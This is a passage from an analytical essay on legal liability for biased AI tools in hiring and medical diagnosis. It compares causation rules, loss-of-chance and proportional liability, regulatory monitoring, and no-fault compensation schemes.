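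Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes arguments from Workday that show group claims still face the problem of causation. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is sound, it is like finding 80 misses both with and without the diagnostic tool. The court has not ruled on these points.

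Another objection is that the American government has turned against disparate-impact claims. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* notes that an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to end disparate-impact inquiries. Chang replies that the order did not change the statute, and that the common-law meaning of "agent" is settled and does not depend on any agency's guidance. Age claims are more vulnerable. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that two federal appeals courts have barred job applicants from bringing disparate-impact claims over age.

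Vendors may also say that this kind of liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and would exempt vendors that supply only a tool. Under Chang's test, a vendor whose recommendations recruiters almost never override is an agent, even if the recruiters formally make the final decision. The same reasoning would apply to a diagnostic tool whose readings radiologists nearly always accept, but the statutes in Mobley cover only employment. A patient or a lawyer's client would have to sue under a different law, such as the Equality Act's rules on services. A hospital could defend itself under that Act by showing that the tool was a proportionate way to reduce missed diagnoses. The minority patients would answer that the hospital would have missed even fewer diagnoses if it had used the tool only where it works.

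### Paying for a chance

Courts could instead change what a patient has to prove. Under the doctrine of loss of chance, the harm is the lost prospect of a better outcome. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted this doctrine for medical malpractice in Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), where a doctor had failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a patient with a 37.5% chance of survival. The family received 37.5% of the full damages for his death. England's highest court rejected this approach in Gregg v Scott (2005). A doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, but he received no damages for that loss because he probably would not have been cured even without the mistake.

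Liability in proportion to probability treats the missed diagnosis itself as the harm, but scales the payment to the likelihood that the defendant caused it. Suppose each missed diagnosis costs a patient £100,000, and the tool only adds misses among minority patients. The rules would then produce these results:

| Rule | Patients who receive money | Each receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | None | £0 | £0 |
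| Loss of chance (Massachusetts formula) | 100 | £2,000 | £200,000 |
| Proportional liability | 100 | £20,000 | £2 million |
| Full payment to those the tool harmed | 20 | £100,000 | £2 million |

The Massachusetts formula multiplies the full loss by the fall in the patient's chances. The tool reduced the chance of a correct diagnosis only from 92% to 90%, so the maker would pay for a tenth of the harm. Under proportional liability, the maker would pay the right amount, as it would under the last rule if anyone could identify the 20 patients.

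English courts already value lost chances when a solicitor carelessly ruins a client's lawsuit, even though the usual objection to loss of chance is that a chance is not a real thing to lose. On that view, each patient either would have received the right diagnosis or would not, and the percentage only describes our ignorance. The solicitor precedent would help the claimants in version D, who give up good cases, only if they could first prove that the lawyer was careless, and the memo gave the lawyer no reason for suspicion.

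Proportional liability would give most of the money to patients the tool did not harm. Eighty of the 100 patients would receive £20,000 each despite not being harmed by the tool, while the 20 it harmed would receive only a fifth of their loss. But the present rule is arguably no more accurate. At 100 misses, the maker pays nothing for £2 million of harm. At 170 misses, the tool probably caused each one, so the maker could owe all 170 patients in full, or £17 million, for £9 million of harm. Proportional liability gives the maker a steady reason to reduce the bias on either side of the threshold.

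American courts have occasionally accepted something similar. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because they could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Unlike those women, who knew that the drug had injured them, the patients in the example do not know whether the tool injured them. Berz thinks any broad change to the rules on causation would probably need legislation. Patients would still have to prove negligence or a defect, because these rules deal only with causation and the measure of loss.

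### Monitoring by regulators

Without having to prove who was harmed, a regulator can collect results from many hospitals, compare groups and require the maker to correct the tool. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for harm that develops slowly, as with a missed cancer.

The main difficulty is that small differences take a lot of data to detect. Even if the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 80 versus 100 misses about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 10%, an analyst would need about 3,200 minority patients with the disease from before the tool arrived and as many from afterwards. One hospital might never see that many. The records must also show which group each patient belongs to, and they may not,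 just as ages were missing in Mobley.

Pooling data across a country would solve part of this. For tools that work on text, a regulator could also test for bias without waiting for patients, using the method in Rickman's study: run the same records through the tool with only the gender or ethnicity changed. This removes most of the natural variation between patients, so a much smaller sample can reveal a bias. The method would work well for the drafting tool in version D. It is harder to apply to scans, because nobody can change a patient's ancestry in an image without changing anything else.

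NICE could ask for the miss rates for each patient group before endorsing a tool, which would fit Berz's proposal to shift more of the burden from individual doctors to institutions. If hospitals had known these rates at the start, they could have avoided using the tool on the patients it served badly.

### Compensation without fault

Berz briefly suggests no-fault compensation schemes for defined areas where it is impractical to determine who was responsible. New Zealand already has a general no-fault scheme. Its Accident Compensation Corporation pays people injured by medical treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and in return they mostly cannot sue for damages.

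New Zealand's no-fault scheme still requires that the treatment caused the injury, so a similar fund for AI harms would face the same 100 patients and the same 20%. Legislators could deal with this by letting the fund presume causation in some cases. The American vaccine injury programme, financed by a tax on each dose, presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. An AI fund could likewise presume causation for patients in groups where the tool performs measurably worse. Paying all 100 patients in full would cost £10 million, or £1,000 for each of the 10,000 patients with the disease. Paying each of the 100 a fifth would cost £2 million, or £200 for each patient with the disease.

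Makers might take less care if a fund paid for their mistakes. A levy that rises with the gap between groups would preserve some of their incentive to be careful, provided someone independent measures the gap.

A fund also depends on people applying, and the claimants in version D do not know they have lost anything. Only the maker could find them. It could remove the detail that reveals the claimant's group from each stored request, rerun the requests, and notify the law firms whose clients' estimated prospects improved. Some clients would already have missed the deadline to sue.
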